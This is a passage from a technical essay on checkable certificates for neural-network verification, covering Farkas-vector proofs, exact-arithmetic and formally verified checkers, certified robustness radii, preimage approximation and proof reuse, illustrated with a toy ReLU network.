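If both ReLUs are active, b2 is at least 0 and there is a fifth equation, b2 − f2 = 0. The certificate supplies the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), so we add −2 times equation 1, equation 2 itself and −2 times equation 4:

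−2·(x1 − x2 − b1) + (−2·f1 − b2) − 2·(b1 − f1) = −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2

The terms with b1 and f1 cancel. The remaining sum is largest when x1 is 2, x2 is 1 and b2 is 0, which gives −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so again the total cannot be zero.

Every input makes each ReLU active or inactive, so these leaves cover all the possibilities, and y never lies in [0.25, 0.5].

The vector for the last leaf compresses the hand argument in the first section, which went from b1 to f1 to b2. A solver can build the vector in the same order. To show b1 is at least 1, it uses equation 1 once and records (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). To show f1 is also at least 1, it adds equation 4 and records (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). To show b2 is at most −2, it multiplies this record by −2 and adds equation 2, which gives (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). This last record is the vector that proves the contradiction, since b2 must be at least 0 in this leaf.

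A solver may tighten bounds in this way many thousands of times in one run, and much of that work is irrelevant. Isac and colleagues therefore store only two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and overwrite a vector whenever the solver finds a tighter bound.

Some deductions rely on the ReLU itself and have no Farkas vector. For example, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, with the rule that justifies it and vectors for the bounds that the rule used. The checker accepts only a fixed list of rules.

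To check the whole certificate, the checker walks through the tree, first confirming that the root matches the original question. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two cases of a ReLU in the network, because a proof that left out a case could have a valid vector at every leaf without proving the verdict. At each leaf, it computes the weighted sum and confirms that the largest possible value is negative. It doesn't have to choose which ReLUs to split on or search for multipliers, and it needs no division, which reduces rounding problems. Checking can still take considerable work. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

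### Testing 1.46 million leaves

Isac and colleagues tested proof recording in the verifier Marabou on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. They checked four properties on each of 45 networks, for a total of 180 queries, and Marabou returned UNSAT on 113. Recording the proofs increased its running time by 5.7% on average.

The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the 113 proofs, or about one in 19,000. These 77 were spread across 16 proofs. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many more, perhaps because very small coefficients in its equations made rounding errors worse.

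A rejected leaf could mean that Marabou had missed a violation. The general-purpose solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, therefore rechecked all 77 rejected leaves and found each one UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were right, although part of its evidence was wrong. I find this a persuasive argument for certificates even though no verdict changed. Without a checker, nobody would have known which 16 of the 113 answers needed rechecking, and running an exact solver on a whole network is usually far too slow.

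The repair requires the recipient to trust cvc5 for those 77 leaves, unless cvc5 supplies its own proof, which Isac and colleagues suggest inserting into the tree. Marabou also simplifies each query before its search begins, and in this experiment it started recording proofs only after that step, so the certificates did not protect against a mistake in the simplification. The researchers also had to switch off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because they had not yet written the code to justify them. A solver that produces proofs may therefore have to give up some of the methods that made it fast.

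### Removing the rounding

One response to faulty vectors is to use exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that solvers keep using rounded arithmetic internally but export their multipliers as fractions, which the checker handles without rounding. This is feasible because the weights in a stored network are finite binary numbers, which fractions can represent exactly.

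Gokavarapu writes all the constraints as inequalities of the form "weighted sum ≤ number". The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel completely, and that the number left on the right is below zero. Suppose the constraints on a variable v are 3v ≤ 1 and −v ≤ −1/2, which require v to be at most 1/3 and at least 1/2. With the multipliers 1/3 and 1, the sum is 0 ≤ −1/6, which is false, so the constraints contradict each other.

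If a solver rounds 1/3 to 0.333, the sum leaves −0.001v on the left and the checker rejects the certificate, although the contradiction is real. The solver must therefore convert its rounded multipliers to suitable fractions before using an exact checker like this one. The version used for Marabou can accept a certificate with a small leftover term if the range of v is known.

The same method can justify an intermediate result. If some combination of the constraints adds up to "f1 is at least 1", the checker can accept that bound and use it in later steps. Gokavarapu also proves that showing a contradiction among constraints on d variables never requires more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many constraints there are. The exact check takes little computation. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the check's running time grows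 in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

A checker that uses exact arithmetic cannot turn a slightly positive total into a negative one by rounding. The computer that runs the network may still round, which is a separate problem.

### Who checks the checker?

The Imandra version of Marabou's checker uses exact arithmetic, and Imandra has verified that if the checker's code accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

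The proof works up the tree from the leaves to show that the problem at the root has no solution. At each leaf, a valid vector rules out any solution, by the easy half of Farkas' lemma. At each split, the two cases cover every possibility, so any solution to the problem above the split would also solve one of the problems below it. If neither of those has a solution, the problem above has none either.

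*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* compares the new checker with Marabou's original one on two sets of problems, one involving a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and the other involving robot controllers with 32 ReLUs. The comparison used only the 456 proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and both checkers accepted all of them. The new checker therefore found no mistakes by the original on these problems, but it gave more confidence in the results.

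The Imandra checker was much slower than Marabou's original checker. Marabou needed an average of 5.40 seconds to solve a collision problem, and its original checker needed 0.003 seconds to check the proof, while the Imandra checker needed 24.64 seconds. For the robot problems, the corresponding averages were 5.62, 0.03 and 26.72 seconds. Exact arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. Another reported cause is the use of lists, which are convenient for proving theorems about a program but slow to search, and better data structures are expected to help. Checking an answer with Imandra took more than four times as long as finding it, whereas with certifying algorithms checking is usually faster. The recipient may still prefer a slow checker with a correctness proof to a fast one without.

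The theorem covers the query, which is the list of equations, ranges and ReLUs, but not the program that translated the network into that list. The experiment also ran without Marabou's deductions from the ReLUs themselves, because Farkas vectors alone can't justify them.

Researchers have gone further for binarised neural networks, in which every neuron's value is a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1. Such a neuron outputs 1 when enough of its inputs have the right value. This involves no rounding, and questions about the network become questions of pure logic, for which checkable proofs have long been routine. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues built a solver for these networks and a checker whose correctness proof extends down to the machine code. Programmers normally write in a readable language, which a compiler translates into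 machine code. A proof about the machine code still holds if the compiler makes an error, which could undermine a proof about the readable version.

Their checker also found a real fault. In one situation the solver reversed the meaning of a neuron's inputs but did not update the records it used to track them, so it sometimes drew false conclusions. Running benchmark problems through the checker exposed the bug, which ordinary testing would have had difficulty finding, according to the paper. Unlike this bug, the 77 leaves that failed for Marabou had turned out to be harmless.

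### How much work to leave to the checker

A practical drawback of Marabou's certificates is that they depend on how Marabou works. The solvers that do best at VNN-COMP use other methods and don't routinely produce Farkas vectors. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) presents a format that many of them can share, based on the leading solvers' common practice of splitting on whether neurons are active.

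A proof in this format lists the leaves of the tree and records which neurons are active and which are inactive in each. It contains no multipliers, so the checker has to establish independently that each leaf is contradictory. The checker first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, then passes each leaf to Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems.

The evaluation used 400 UNSAT problems from 16 image-classification networks and allowed 1,000 seconds per problem for solving, writing the proof and checking it. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. These totals depend on the speed of the solvers as well as the checkers, so they don't show how much the new format contributed. The format also worked with more than one solver, which is better evidence of its usefulness. The checker confirmed between 93.7% and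 99.4% of the proofs that different configurations of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN produced.

The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with roughly 20,000 for each of those solvers, but the 800 lines don't include Gurobi. The recipient has to trust Gurobi's answer at every leaf, and the leaves can be hard to solve. In proofs from α,β-CROWN, an average of 414 neurons were still undecided at a leaf, so Gurobi may have to do a lot of splitting itself. McConnell and colleagues warned against a checker that simply solves the problem again, and this one partly does that. Duong and colleagues reply that proof checkers commonly assume a few outside tools are correct, and they suggest running several such tools in case one is wrong. They also examined their own code with CrossHair, which explores the paths a program can take, but only up to a limited depth.

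Their certificates still provide some protection, because the checker may catch a case that the solver skipped or wrongly dismissed. The check isn't fully independent, though. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, as α,β-CROWN does for some problems, so an error in Gurobi could make both the solver and the checker wrong. A Farkas vector at each leaf would be better evidence, since anyone could then check the leaf with multiplication and addition.

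The opposite approach is to have the solver write out its reasoning in steps that the checker can confirm immediately. Yang and colleagues did this for binarised networks by adding a type of proof step that handles neurons directly. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these conditions hold: x1 is 1, x2 is 0, x3 is 1. If the neuron outputs 0, then x1 and x3 cannot both be 1, which the checker can confirm by counting. In a standard logical format, the same neuron becomes many small statements that the proof has to work through.

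This considerably affects how many answers come with usable evidence. On 125 UNSAT problems about whether flipping a few input bits can change a network's output, Yang and colleagues' solver answered all 125, and their checker confirmed 124. A rival solver called RoundingSat, which used a more general format, answered 123, but its checker finished only 67 of the proofs within the time limit. A recipient who insisted on checked answers would have to discard nearly half of RoundingSat's results.

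### Certifying a count

Yang and colleagues argue that for many trained networks, asking whether any input violates a property isn't very informative, because some almost always do. It may be more useful to know how many do. Listing them all is usually impossible, so their program estimates the number by adding random constraints, each of which excludes about half of the remaining violating inputs. When few enough are left, it counts them and doubles the count once for each constraint. If 50 violating inputs remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2¹⁰, or 51,200.

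The certificate for such an estimate combines counterexamples with UNSAT proofs. It lists the remaining violating inputs, and the checker confirms each one. The checker also has the solver prove that there are no others, which is an UNSAT statement, and checks that proof. The method delivered fully checked counts for 827 of 960 problems, compared with 41 for an earlier method that used a standard logical format.

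The recipient gets an estimate of the number of violating inputs. At the settings used in the experiments, there is at least an 80% probability that the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. For an estimate of 51,200, that range is about 28,000 to 92,000. The check also assumes that the solver chose its constraints at random. If somebody had picked constraints that excluded most of the violating inputs, the estimate would be far too low even if every listed input and every UNSAT proof were valid.

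## What further questions can the same certificate answer?

The question about the toy network was whether its output y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The hand argument in the first section answered it by limiting each value in turn, a method called bound propagation. With both upper and lower limits, b1 lies between 1 and 4, b2 lies between −8 and −2, and y is always 0. The verdict covers only one range of outputs, but these bounds rule out every range that excludes 0, so they also show that y is never 0.1 or 7.

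The bounds also show how much the network could change without affecting the result. Since b2 is never above −2, a developer could add any constant up to 2 to the last neuron's input and the output would still be 0 for every permitted input.

The recipient can reuse the Farkas vectors from the previous section in a similar way. Only one of the three leaves involves y, and its contradiction uses the constraint that y is at least 0.25. The contradiction remains if 0.25 is replaced with any other positive number. The recipient can therefore test a different range of positive outputs by rerunning the checker on the old certificate, without going back to the solver.

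Multipliers can also prove a limit on any chosen quantity, as they did for f1 in the previous section. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* calls such a list of multipliers a "dual bound certificate". For a classifier, one useful quantity is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Suppose a solver has to prove that the margin is never negative, and its multipliers add up to "the margin is at least 0.7". The checker accepts the proof, and a recipient who does the same addition also learns that the margin is at least 0.7.

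### From a margin to a radius

A margin is a difference between output scores, but someone worried about tampering wants to know how far the input can move before the prediction changes. The two are related by a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If the margin for an image is 3 and L is 2, the predicted class cannot change until the image has moved by at least 1.5. This distance is called a certified radius, and the guarantee also holds for every smaller distance.

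The method is exact for a classifier that takes the sign of one weighted sum. For deep networks, a good L is hard to find. A simple approach is to multiply together the largest factors by which the layers can stretch a distance. In the toy network, x1 − x2 can change by up to √2 times the distance moved, the ReLUs never stretch anything, and the weight of −2 doubles the result, so this approach gives an L of about 2.83. But the smallest valid L is 0, because the toy network outputs 0 for every input (f1 is never negative, so b2 is never positive). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that bounds of this kind tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and that finding the best constant near one input is intractable in general. A radius based on too large an L is still valid, but it may be too small to be useful.

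### Certifying with random noise

Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier around the network instead of analysing the network itself. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network classify the noisy copies, and returns the most probable class.

Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

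R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability p into a number of standard deviations from the mean. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below that point. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so R is about 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

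When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross into another class. Among all networks that give the top class a probability of at least pA, the one whose top-class probability falls the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. With two classes, that probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, it is still 63% at a distance of 1 and reaches 50%, equal to the rival class, at 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. The guaranteed distance can't be increased without more information, because for any larger distance some network fits the same two probabilities and changes its answer.

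The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. The network would have to assign about 99,100 of these copies to that class to give a bound of 0.99. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.9 even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the top class, and a million copies would raise this maximum only to about 2.2.

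A recipient can easily recheck the formula, but not the probabilities. To check those, the recipient has to redo the calculation with fresh noise, because a supplier who handed over its own noise could have drawn many batches and kept the luckiest one. This requires access to the network and takes about as long as the original calculation, which in the 2019 experiments was 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection.

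The radius also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network gets no guarantee. For every prediction, the smoothed classifier has to take a vote over noisy copies of the input, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image and 1% with 10,000.

### Which inputs are safe?

When a property fails, a counterexample identifies one bad input, but the recipient may also want to know which inputs the network handles correctly. A preimage is the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates it from the inside, with a set in which every input is proved safe, or from the outside, with a set that contains every safe input.

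The first ReLU of the toy network shows how this works. Let x1 range from 0 to 2 and x2 from −1 to 1, and require f1 to be at most 1.5. The property fails, since the input (2, −1) gives 3, but we can still find inputs that are safe by bounding the ReLU with a straight line. The ReLU's input b1 = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 3, and over this range its output is never above 0.75·(b1 + 1). This bound is at most 1.5 whenever b1 is at most 1, so every input with x1 − x2 ≤ 1 is safe. These make up half of the permitted inputs.

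The straight line left some safe inputs unproved, so the next step is to split into two cases at the bend. When b1 is negative, f1 is 0 and the input is safe. Otherwise f1 equals b1, and the input is safe exactly when x1 − x2 ≤ 1.5. The proved set now contains all the safe inputs, which are about 72% of all inputs.

PREMAP does this for whole networks. It repeatedly splits the inputs into smaller regions, calculates linear bounds for each, and returns a collection of flat-sided regions that don't overlap. A user can stop it at any time and still have a valid answer.

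Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. For one set of starting conditions, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to determine that the network did not always choose the required action. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two regions where it always does, which together covered 94.9% of the preimage, the set of inputs that lead to that action. For a small network that assigns vehicles to parking spaces, an exact method took an average of 53 minutes to find the whole preimage, while PREMAP covered 94.5% of it in about a second.

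PREMAP performed poorly when an attacker could change a large patch of an image. With an 8-by-7-pixel patch in the corner of a handwritten digit, it covered only 21% of the preimage after 11 minutes. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. Their version was at least ten times faster on control tasks and completed three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit.

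A list of regions is a certificate only if it includes a proof for each region, such as a set of Farkas vectors. Otherwise, the recipient must run a solver on each one. Some methods give up proof to handle larger problems. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents RF-ProVe, which learns the regions from samples and guarantees only with high confidence that they contain few unsafe inputs. That can be enough when the regions only guide a search. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate preimages to help train a network that serves as a safety certificate, then relies on formal verification for the final guarantee.

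### How many inputs are safe?

The size of a set of inputs proved safe gives a lower bound on the proportion of all inputs that are safe. Zhang and colleagues call a claim such as "at least 90% of these inputs are safe" a quantitative property. They tested one on VCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid collisions. In their scenario, one aircraft is climbing, the other is descending, and the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP found regions that cover 90.8% of the scenario's inputs and in which the network always gives that advisory. The other 9.2% may contain errors, or PREMAP may not yet have found a proof for them.

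Proving some inputs unsafe would narrow this uncertainty. The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for both safe and unsafe regions, which gives a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. In the ReLU example, the first straight line proved half of the inputs safe. A ReLU's output is also never less than its input, so the 28% of inputs with x1 − x2 above 1.5 are all unsafe. The safe proportion must therefore be between 50% and 72%, even before the split.

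These percentages treat all permitted inputs as equally likely, which may be far from true in use. A recipient needs the safe set, not just the percentage, to correct for this. For example, if x1 is always 2 in practice, an input is safe only when x2 is at least 0.5. If x2 is also spread evenly over its range, the safe proportion falls from 72% to 25%. The recipient can calculate this from the safe set without analysing the network again.

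PREMAP proves that the inputs inside its regions are safe, but it estimates the regions' volumes from random samples, so the volumes are uncertain. Björklund and colleagues therefore added confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide for most of their tasks with 2,000 samples. They also let users give some inputs more weight than others.

### One proof for many regions

A single question about robustness can involve millions of input regions. If an attacker may change any three pixels of a 28-by-28-pixel image, there are about 80 million ways to choose them. A tool called Calzone reduces the work by testing larger groups of pixels. If the prediction is safe when all 30 pixels in a group can change, it is also safe for each of the 4,060 sets of three within the group.

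The solver can also reuse work between proofs for different groups. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) does this with templates, which are ranges of values at an inner layer that the solver has already proved safe. In the toy network, any f1 between 0 and 100 leads to an output of 0, so this range can be a template. For a new set of inputs with x1 between 5 and 6 and x2 between 0 and 1, f1 is between 4 and 6. This range is within the template, so the solver can stop without analysing the rest of the network.

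Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, work out when this saves time. In a network with L layers and a template after layer k, the speedup is roughly

1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L),

where ρ is the proportion of queries that fit the template and c is the cost of making and consulting templates, as a fraction of the original work. With seven layers, a template after the second and 80% of queries fitting it, the solver avoids 57% of the work and runs about 2.3 times as fast if c is negligible. If only 5% fit, it avoids less than 4%, and the templates may cost more than they save.

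A template must be broad enough to cover many queries but narrow enough for the solver to prove it safe. These aims conflict when different queries leave different ReLUs undecided, meaning their inputs could be positive or negative. A template that covers all the queries must leave all of those ReLUs undecided, and each one loosens the bounds. Das and colleagues found that templates usually fitted more queries when more neurons were decided in the same large share of queries. Templates at later layers tended to fit more queries for this reason, but a match there skips less work.

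The experiments used 750,000 queries for each network. On the queries that Calzone generated, the existing policy of placing templates at fixed layers made some networks 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast to verify and slowed others down by 1% to 14%. For an ordinarily trained network that classified small colour photographs, no query fitted a template. Networks trained to be easier to certify generally did better. The paper's tool, FastCert, first tries 200 queries per image and uses templates only where they seem likely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average, and where templates were useless, it usually slowed verification by a few percent at most.

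### When the network changes

A verdict applies only to the exact network that the solver examined. Developers often modify a network afterwards, for instance by quantising it (storing the weights with fewer digits) or fine-tuning it (training it further). The old verdict is then little evidence about the modified network, but the old certificate may still be valid for it.

Suppose quantisation changes the toy network's weight from −2 to −1.9. The vector for the leaf where both ReLUs are active was (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). With the new weight, the terms in f1 no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

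−2·x1 + 2·x2 + 0.1·f1 − b2.

Since f1 is at most 4, the largest possible value is −4 + 2 + 0.4 = −1.6. This is still negative, so the contradiction holds. The other two leaves don't involve the changed weight, so the whole certificate remains valid for the new network.

If the weight changes to −1 instead, the leftover term is f1, the largest value is 2, and the checker rejects the vector. The property is still true, and the solver can prove it with the vector (−1, 1, 0, −1, 0). It doesn't have to look for new splits, because the old tree still works.

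*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools IVAN and I-IVAN reuse successful splits between related networks, while FANC transfers bounds to approximate versions of a network. These methods use the old proof as a hint, so the solver still has to confirm every step with the new weights. The hint is more likely to be useless after larger changes to the network.

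### Clauses learned from a proof

Solvers can also reuse part of a proof within a single search. When a solver finds that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible, it can record this as a conflict clause and skip the combination whenever it comes up again. Shorter clauses are more useful because they exclude more combinations.

In the middle leaf of the toy proof, the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. The contradiction there arises because f2 is 0 while y must be at least 0.25, and it does not depend on the state of the first ReLU. The solver can therefore learn that the second ReLU is never inactive when y is in the range in question. This clause excludes half of all combinations of ReLU states, while a clause ruling out only this pair of states would exclude a quarter.

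*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) automates this reasoning. Its solver finds the bounds that a Farkas vector uses, traces them back to the splits that produced them, and leaves the other splits out of the clause. The method adapts Isac and colleagues' earlier analysis for shrinking proofs, which made them about ten times smaller by discarding unused intermediate results.

PICID answered UNSAT queries 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average as a version of Marabou that produced proofs in the same format. On SAT queries it ranged from 0.66 to 2.9 times as fast, so it was sometimes slower. Because these figures reflect a wider redesign of the solver, they don't show how much the learned clauses contributed. NeuralSAT was faster than PICID and answered all 180 ACAS Xu queries, while PICID answered 137. However, checkers fully confirmed 94 of PICID's UNSAT proofs on that benchmark and 58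 of NeuralSAT's.

A solver can keep its clauses for later queries, as long as each new query is at least as strict as the one that produced them. In the toy network with x1 from 2 to 3, the first ReLU cannot be inactive. This is still true if x1 is limited to between 2.5 and 3. But if x1 can range from 0 to 3, b1 can be as low as −1, and a solver that relied on the old clause could miss a real violation. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that clauses carry over to any query on the same network whose inputs and outputs lie within those of the earlier query.

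Reusing clauses reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds on queries that a solver repeatedly splits into smaller input regions when it runs out of time. It helped much less in finding a minimal set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse, and for those the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

Gokavarapu's design would also combine results from different branches. If a margin is at least 0.3 in one branch and at least 0.5 in the other, it is at least 0.3 in both. The solver could record that bound as a lemma with its own certificate and use it elsewhere in the search.

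### Could repeated verdicts provide the same data?

A recipient who can run a solver may not need a certificate to find a number such as the largest safe radius around an image. Suppose that radius is between 0 and 1. The recipient first asks whether a radius of 0.5 is safe, then halves the interval with each answer, as in the earlier search for a violating input. After ten queries the interval is 1/1,024 wide, which gives the radius to within 0.001. This may be a better answer than a certificate would provide, because radii from Lipschitz constants and smoothing are only lower limits and can be much smaller than the true radius.

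This objection is sound for a single number, but the ten queries can take a long time. Elsaleh and colleagues used this method on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, again with a precision of 0.001. Marabou found the radius within the time limit for only 160. When it kept the clauses from queries with larger radii, it succeeded for 185, and the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. This 1.35-fold speedup is useful, but most of the images remained unsolved.

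Repeated yes-or-no verdicts are a poor way to find the set of safe inputs. In the ReLU example, the safe inputs lie on one side of the slanted line x1 − x2 = 1.5. A recipient who asks about rectangular regions can only approximate this line, whereas a certificate can state the inequality directly. The difficulty grows with the number of input variables. A network that controls a simulated lunar lander has eight, so dividing each range into ten parts gives 100 million regions. PREMAP covered 75% of one preimage for this network with 97 regions.

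The recipient also has to trust every UNSAT answer in the search. If the true radius is 0.3 and the solver wrongly accepts 0.5, the search never returns to smaller values, so the final answer will be at least 0.5 even if every later verdict is correct. An UNSAT certificate at the final radius is enough to prevent this, because it also covers every smaller radius. A counterexample just above the final radius shows that the true radius is not much larger.

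## Does a certificate explain why the network is safe?

Anyone can check the three-leaf certificate for the toy network with pencil and paper, and will then know that the output y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but they may still not understand why. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for software systems in general. A tool gives its user knowledge that a system meets its specification by supplying an assertion (the verdict) and a justification (the certificate). But certificates and counterexamples "only provide rudimentary understanding" of why the system works the way it does. For a fuller understanding, the paper turns to causes.

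### What would have to change?

A long tradition in philosophy holds that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this idea into a mathematical definition. They describe a system as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones by a fixed function. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by force and recalculates whatever depends on it. In a particular run, the values of some variables are a cause of an effect if:

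- the variables had those values and the effect occurred
- some intervention on those variables would have prevented the effect
- no smaller group of the variables meets both conditions

(The full version of the condition about interventions is more complicated, and Halpern and Pearl have revised it several times.)

A neural network already has this form. In the toy network, for example, the input (2, 0) gives b2 = −4 and y = 0. Forcing b2 to 0.3 would make y 0.3, which violates the property, so the value of b2 is a cause of the safe output. The value of f1 is not a cause, because y is 0 for every value the first ReLU can return.

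Much of this research explains failures. In *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023) point out that counterexamples and other certificates can be too large for people to understand, and look for the part of a failed run that caused the failure. In their example, a driver leaves a northbound highway at exit B, drives straight east through a small town and gets stuck in traffic on access road B. To test whether taking exit B was a cause, they compare the actual route only with the most similar routes that avoid that exit. Less similar routes can avoid it and still reach the jam, because a driver can turn towards it inside the town. The most similar routes change a single step, leaving at exit A or C and then going straight east. Neither meets the jam, so exit B was a cause. They prove that a computer can run this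 test efficiently for three ways of measuring similarity.

An UNSAT answer comes with no failed run to examine, but one can still investigate what the answer depends on by changing the specification or the system and checking whether the property still holds.

### Vacuity and coverage

A property holds vacuously if part of its statement makes no difference to the result. *LASA* (2025), a paper on generating properties for checking chip security, gives the usual example: "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies this, even if it would never grant one. One can detect this by replacing "grant" with something always true and then with something always false. If the verdict is the same both times, the part about grants has no effect.

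The same test works on a network's safety property, which says that if x lies in X, then N(x) lies in S. Replacing "x lies in X" with something false always gives a true statement. The condition on the inputs therefore has no effect exactly when the output is acceptable for every input. This is true of the toy network, where y is 0 even for inputs outside the permitted ranges. An ACAS Xu network that never selected "clear of conflict" would be a more worrying case. It would satisfy the requirement not to select "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, but it would also give pilots warnings when there were no other aircraft nearby.

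A mistake in the input ranges can also leave X empty, in which case every network satisfies the property. A certificate can expose the mistake, because the contradictory input limits are enough to prove UNSAT. A recipient who sees that the proof uses no equation from the network knows that something is wrong. A bare UNSAT verdict would not reveal this.

According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), in 2001 researchers described vacuity and an efficient way to detect it, and commercial model checkers now routinely test for it after a property passes. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) extends the idea to policies that an AI system learns by trial and error under a formal specification. A policy can satisfy its specification even though part of the specification had no effect on what the system learned.

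Coverage checks change the system and keep the specification fixed. In the version Baier and colleagues describe, we flip one fact about one state and run the check again. If the property now fails, the original result depended on that state, and the state is called covered.

Suppose the only route to a vault passes through door A and then door B, both locked, and the property is that every route to the vault includes a locked door. If we unlock only A in the model, B still protects the vault, and if we unlock only B, A does. Neither door is covered, which could suggest that neither matters. Halpern and Pearl's definition handles this case better, because it counts a door as a cause if unlocking it breaks the property after some other change that doesn't break the property on its own. Once B is unlocked, unlocking A exposes the vault, so A is a cause. B is a cause by the same reasoning.

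### Which neurons does a proof need?

Proofs about ordinary programs often contain something a programmer would recognise, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) contrasts these with proofs about neural networks, which describe complicated shapes in a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper's method, SuPFEx, looks for the small part of such a proof that matters most for proving the property. In the 2023 study, the properties were that a network classifies an image the same way as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

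SuPFEx examines the last hidden layer, where only one weighted sum remains before the output. Bound propagation has already given each neuron there a range that contains its value for every permitted input. Banerjee and colleagues call each range a proof feature. They prune a feature by setting its neuron's outgoing weights to zero. A set of features is sufficient if the solver can still prove the property with all the others pruned.

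For example, suppose the margin between the correct class and its only rival is

3a + 2b − c + 0.5d,

where a lies between 1 and 2 and the other three neurons lie between 0 and 1. The margin is at least 3 − 1 = 2, so the classification is safe. SuPFEx ranks the neurons by multiplying the size of each weight by the largest size the neuron's value can have, which gives 6 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c and 0.5 for d. It then tries to manage with the top half of the list. With only a and b, the margin is at least 3, so it prunes c and d. With only a, the margin is still at least 3, so b goes too.

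When the top half isn't enough, the algorithm keeps those neurons for good and repeats the procedure on the lower half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 1,000 neurons take about ten calls to the solver. The resulting set is always sufficient but may not be the smallest.

One of the networks in the 2023 experiments recognised handwritten digits and had 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer. Over 410 proofs, SuPFEx reduced these to an average of 5.57, and half of the proofs needed three or fewer. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) published a revised version under the same title, renaming the method ProFIt and using a stronger solver. The average for the same type of network was 6.02 over 415 proofs, compared with 93.29 when the algorithm considered the neurons in random order. The average was larger for an ordinarily trained network that classified colour photographs, where ProFIt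 reduced 100 neurons to 11.12.

These small sets are easy to mistake for shorter proofs. In the example above, a is sufficient on its own only because pruning also removed c, and c lowers the margin. The real network still contains c, and if c could reach 4, the margin could fall to −1. The original proof therefore needs an upper limit on c, which the explanation leaves out.

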